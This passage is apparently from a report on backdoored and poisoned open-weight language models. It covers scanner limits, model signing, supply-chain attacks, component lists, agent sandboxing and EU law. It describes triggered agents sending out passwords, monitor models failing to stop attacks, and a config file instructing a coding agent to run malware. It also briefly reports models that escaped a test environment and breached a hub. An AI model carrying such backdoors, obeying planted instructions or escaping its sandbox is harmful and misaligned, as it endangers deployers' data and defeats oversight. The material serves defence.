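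How much a clean scan lowers the risk of a backdoor depends on which backdoors the scanner can detect. If p is the chance that a model contains a backdoor before the scan, d is the chance that the scanner finds it, and clean models always pass, then the risk after a clean scan is p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd), the same formula used earlier for the lack of public reports. With p at 1%, a clean scan lowers the risk to about 0.12% for backdoors like the fixed-reply ones in Microsoft's tests, where d is 88%. If the trigger is a topic or a style of writing and d is only 5%, the risk falls to 0.95%.

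Running more scanners helps only if they miss different backdoors. Two scanners that both look for memorised strings will probably miss the same ones. Monitoring a model in use could catch some of the backdoors that scanners miss, but only once a trigger has appeared.

A clean result also applies only to the exact version of the model tested. If fine-tuning is the trigger, the downloaded model can pass every test and misbehave only after the company has fine-tuned it, so the company would have to test the fine-tuned model as well.

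## What can those who build on someone else's model do, and who is responsible?

No test can guarantee that a downloaded model is free of backdoors, so the companies that use one also need to know where it came from and to limit what it can do. Four parties usually share this work, although one company may play several of the roles:

| Party | What it can know | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | The training data, the training process and who had access to them | Filter data, keep records, sign the model, publish warnings and corrected versions |
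| Hosting hub, such as Hugging Face | The uploaded files, the accounts behind them and the declared links between models | Check signatures, scan files, remove models, warn users |
| Downstream developer | Its own data and changes, plus whatever the base-model developer has published | Choose the base model, test it before and after fine-tuning, record its origin |
| Deployer, which runs the product | What the product does and which data and tools it can reach | Restrict access, monitor use, switch the product off |

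The base-model developer has the best chance of preventing poisoning, because those who build on the model can rarely see its training data. The deployer has the most control over the damage poisoning causes, but its ordinary tests reveal little about whether the model is poisoned. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model of the same size.

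### How model signing works

Signing lets a downloader check that a model's files are the ones a particular developer released. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for doing this:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights and the settings needed to run the model.
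2. It puts the hashes in a list, called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the developer holds.
4. The downloader uses the matching public key to check the signature, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

In symbols, with H for the hash function:

manifest m = (H(file 1), H(file 2), …, H(file n))

signature s = Sign(private key, m)

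The model passes the check if s is a valid signature of m and every recomputed hash matches. Changing a single weight changes a hash, so the model fails.

Anyone who steals a developer's private key can sign malicious models in the developer's name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid keeping such a key. The developer's training system gets a certificate that is tied to the system's identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The system then records the signature and certificate in a log, which the developer can monitor for models signed in its name without permission. Anyone can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

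*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, recommends that model hubs check a model's signature when they receive it, and that users check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it. The chip maker NVIDIA has signed every model in its catalogue since March 2025. On Hugging Face, signing was rare in 2023, according to research cited in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024).

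### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. This matters because attackers can breach a hub. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face, as Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. Signing could also have exposed PoisonGPT, which imitated EleutherAI's name, but only if EleutherAI had signed its models and users had checked that the signature was EleutherAI's, since an impostor can produce a valid signature under its own name.

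A signature on a model does not show that the training data were clean. If 250 poisoned documents got past a developer's filters, the developer would sign the resulting model in good faith. The signature also does not carry over to modified versions. Quantisation changes the weights file, so whoever quantises a model has to sign the new version, and users have to trust that person or company as well as the original developer.

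CoSAI proposes adding signed statements about how a developer made a model and how well it scored on tests, which would tie each claim to someone who could lose the public's trust if it proved false. But CoSAI goes too far in arguing that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature can help a developer prove that someone else altered the model later, but it doesn't show how carefully the developer chose the data.

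### When malicious software has a genuine signature

Attacks on ordinary software show what can go wrong. In June 2026, attackers planted malware in 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. Packages are ready-made code that other developers build into their own programs. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), the attackers used a compromised GitHub account to add the malware. The project's own automated system then published the packages.

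Microsoft (2026) investigated the campaign, known as Miasma, and found that the packages carried authentic provenance signatures. The signatures correctly identified the system that published the packages, but the code was already malicious when it reached that system. The malware also stole passwords and other credentials, which it could use to publish infected versions of more packages. It forged the provenance records for those versions.

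Three weeks before Miasma, attackers published 84 malicious package versions with valid provenance. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented attack of its kind. In July, attackers did the same to a project called AsyncAPI. Prabhu (2026) explains in *Coordinated AsyncAPI Supply Chain Attack* that they did not need to steal the project's publishing password, because they could change its code and let its release system publish the malicious versions.

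These attacks involved ordinary software, not poisoned models, but a model developer with an automated release system has the same weakness. Anyone who can alter the weights before the system signs them can get a genuine signature on a malicious model. CoSAI therefore recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again on publication, so that comparing the two would reveal any change in between. The comparison can't detect poison from the training data, because it was already in the model at the first signing.

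### Component lists

A *software bill of materials* is a list of the components in a piece of software. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum set of entries for AI systems. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for customer service could build its list as follows:

1. Record the base model's name, version, developer and hash.
2. Record its ancestry, including any earlier model used for fine-tuning or distillation.
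3. List the datasets, with their hashes, where they came from, and how someone collected and processed them.
4. Add the other software in the product and a link to a database of known vulnerabilities.
5. Sign and date the list, and update it whenever a component changes.

If the base model later turns out to be poisoned, the company can search its lists for the model's name or hash and find every affected product. Without the lists, it would have to ask each team what it had used, and some team members may have left.

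A component list can't show whether a model is clean. An entry such as "collected by web crawling" could describe either a poisoned dataset or a clean one. The signature shows who wrote the list, but not whether its entries are true or complete. The G7 group warns that the list is not enough on its own and should be connected to tools that track vulnerabilities.

Many models also lack the information needed to fill in such a list. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automated tool to create lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. Only 39% of the lists named any datasets, and only 211 lists had a meaningful description of the model. The tool may have missed details in research papers, but a company that relied on automated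 lists would miss them too. The score measures only whether an entry exists, not whether it is correct.

A list that names only a model's immediate parent is not always enough. Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. To trace one of these back to the original, a company also needs the parent model's list.

### Limiting what an agent can do

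Limits on an agent's access can reduce the harm from a poisoned model even if nobody knows it is poisoned. These ordinary security measures also reduce the harm from prompt injection.

A *sandbox* isolates a program from the rest of the computer or network. In a sandbox that allows connections only to approved addresses, the backdoored agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* could not have downloaded the attacker's program. But attackers can use addresses that a company has good reason to approve. Miasma created public projects in its victims' own GitHub accounts and put the stolen credentials there, so a sandbox that allowed access to GitHub would not have stopped it.

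*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. An agent that answers questions about one customer's order should not be able to read everyone's orders, and a coding agent rarely needs the passwords to a live system. Boisvert and colleagues note that a backdoored agent without access to outside servers could still delete data, change permissions or email private information through an approved tool. A deployer has to restrict each of these actions separately. Their experiments also suggest that monitoring by another model is a poor substitute for limiting access, since none of the four guardrail models they tested reliably stopped the attacks.

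A deployer can also require a person to approve risky commands. If an agent issues 300 commands a day and each takes ten seconds to review, checking them all would take 50 minutes, and the reviewer would probably soon stop reading carefully. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions such as deleting files, sending data outside the company, spending money or running downloaded code. Even then, a malicious command can look normal, such as a download when the user has asked for help setting up software.

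The software around the model needs limits too. In a later wave of Miasma, described in NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers added configuration files to code projects. Certain AI coding tools could run the malware automatically when a developer opened one of these projects. In Cursor, the file instead contained an instruction for the AI agent to run it. Requiring approval for the agent's commands might have helped in Cursor, but not in tools that ran the malware without involving the agent. Deployers should therefore treat outside configuration files as potentially malicious code.

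Limiting what a model can access does little when the harm is in its answers. A sandbox will not stop a poisoned model from recommending one brand, repeating a false medical claim or writing insecure code that someone later installs elsewhere.

### What is advice and what is law?

Most official texts on poisoning are advice. NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives developers a common vocabulary for attacks and defences. *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, is more practical. It recommends using trusted sources, recording where data came from, and using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. It also covers the two web attacks that Carlini and colleagues described. Neither these two texts nor the G7's component list is legally binding.

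The EU's AI Act is binding, but its requirements depend on the kind of system. Article 15, which explicitly mentions data poisoning, requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data or pretrained components. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI built into some medical devices. Customer-service chatbots and coding assistants often fall outside this category.

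The duty also does not apply yet, because an amending law extended the deadlines. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

General-purpose models have had their own rules since 2 August 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. These rules do not single out data poisoning, but a developer could hardly assess a model's security properly without considering it.

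The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model falls well below that. At about six operations per parameter per token, its pretraining took roughly:

6 × 7 billion × 5.9 trillion = 2.5 × 10²³ operations

This is about a fortieth of the threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models, but these extra duties will not apply to many popular open-weight models.

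The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give downstream companies technical documentation, but it exempts free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. A company that builds on a freely shared model may therefore be entitled to less information than one that pays for a closed model. Companies that build on a model usually do not take on its developer's duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, they generally do so only if their modifications use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

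| Text | What it covers | Legal force as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Terms for attacks and defences | Voluntary |
| US-led data security guidance | Trusted sources, provenance, hashes, signatures | Voluntary |
| G7 component list | Records of models, datasets and software | Voluntary |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Measures against data and model poisoning | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
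| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity, incident reports | Binding since August 2025 |

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models by evaluating the models, restricting access to them and fining their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before then, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The first formal cases the Commission is preparing, against OpenAI and Anthropic, concern agents that escaped from test environments, so they may do little to settle what the law requires developers to do about poisoning.

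### If a popular model turned out to be backdoored

Suppose a researcher discovers a backdoor in a popular open-weight model. When an agent built on the model reads a certain phrase, the agent sends passwords to an outside server.

A researcher who finds a backdoor would normally tell the developer and the hub privately first, so that they could confirm it and prepare a warning. Deployers need to know next, but it is hard to decide how much to tell them. Publishing the trigger would let every company test its products and block the phrase, but it would also let anyone attack products that nobody had fixed yet. Keeping the trigger secret briefly makes sense if there is no sign that attackers are using it. If they already are, secrecy mainly harms the companies that need to defend themselves. Blocking the exact phrase is only a stopgap, because backdoors can also respond to similar phrases.

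The AI Act's incident rules may not require the developer to report the discovery. They apply to models above the threshold for systemic risk, and a model of this size would probably fall below it. Even above the threshold, the rules cover only serious incidents, which the Act defines by the harm they cause, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A backdoor found before anyone uses it might not qualify. But if an agent has already leaked personal data, EU data-protection law generally requires the company responsible for the data to notify a regulator within 72 hours.

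### Finding the descendants

The hub can start with its records of which parent models developers have declared, but the chain of records breaks easily. If each developer names the parent model 70% of the time, the chance that the records connect a model three steps down to the original is 34% (0.7³). If one developer doesn't name the parent, every model built on that developer's model is also cut off from the original in the records.

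The hub could use file hashes to find exact copies under other names, but not fine-tuned or quantised versions. To find those, it could compare the weights, since fine-tuning often leaves them close to their original values. Distilled models are harder to find because they need not share any weights with the original. Finding them would depend on records of which models' answers a developer had trained on.

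None of this reaches undisclosed models that companies keep on their own servers. The hub would have to rely on a public warning and on those companies knowing which models they had built on. Good component lists would help most here.

Each model built on a backdoored one also needs its own test, since later training may have changed the backdoor. A company that knows the trigger can measure how often it activates the backdoor in its own version.

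### Why nobody can recall the copies

The hub can stop new downloads by removing the model, and the developer can publish a corrected version, but neither can change the copies people already have. A downloaded model is a set of files that can run without contacting its developer, so there may be no way to switch it off or find out who has it.

The law does not remove this obstacle. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September 2026 that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Such an order could stop a developer from distributing a model in the EU, but the developer could not retrieve copies from people it could not identify.

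Ordinary software has a similar problem. Red Hat removed the infected versions of its packages after the Miasma attack, but Microsoft still advised companies to look for copies already installed and to replace any passwords and keys that might have leaked. Deployers of the backdoored model would have to do the same. They should first cut off the agent's access to sensitive tools, then search their logs for the trigger and for connections to the attacker's server. Moving to a clean base model would take longer and would not make the stolen passwords safe again.

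Deployers would probably bear much of the cost, even though the fault began with the base model. Many open-weight models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides them "as is", without a warranty. A company that downloaded one for free may therefore have little claim against its developer, while the company's own customers may have a contractual claim against it. The company's position would be worse if it had received the warning and kept the agent running with the same access.
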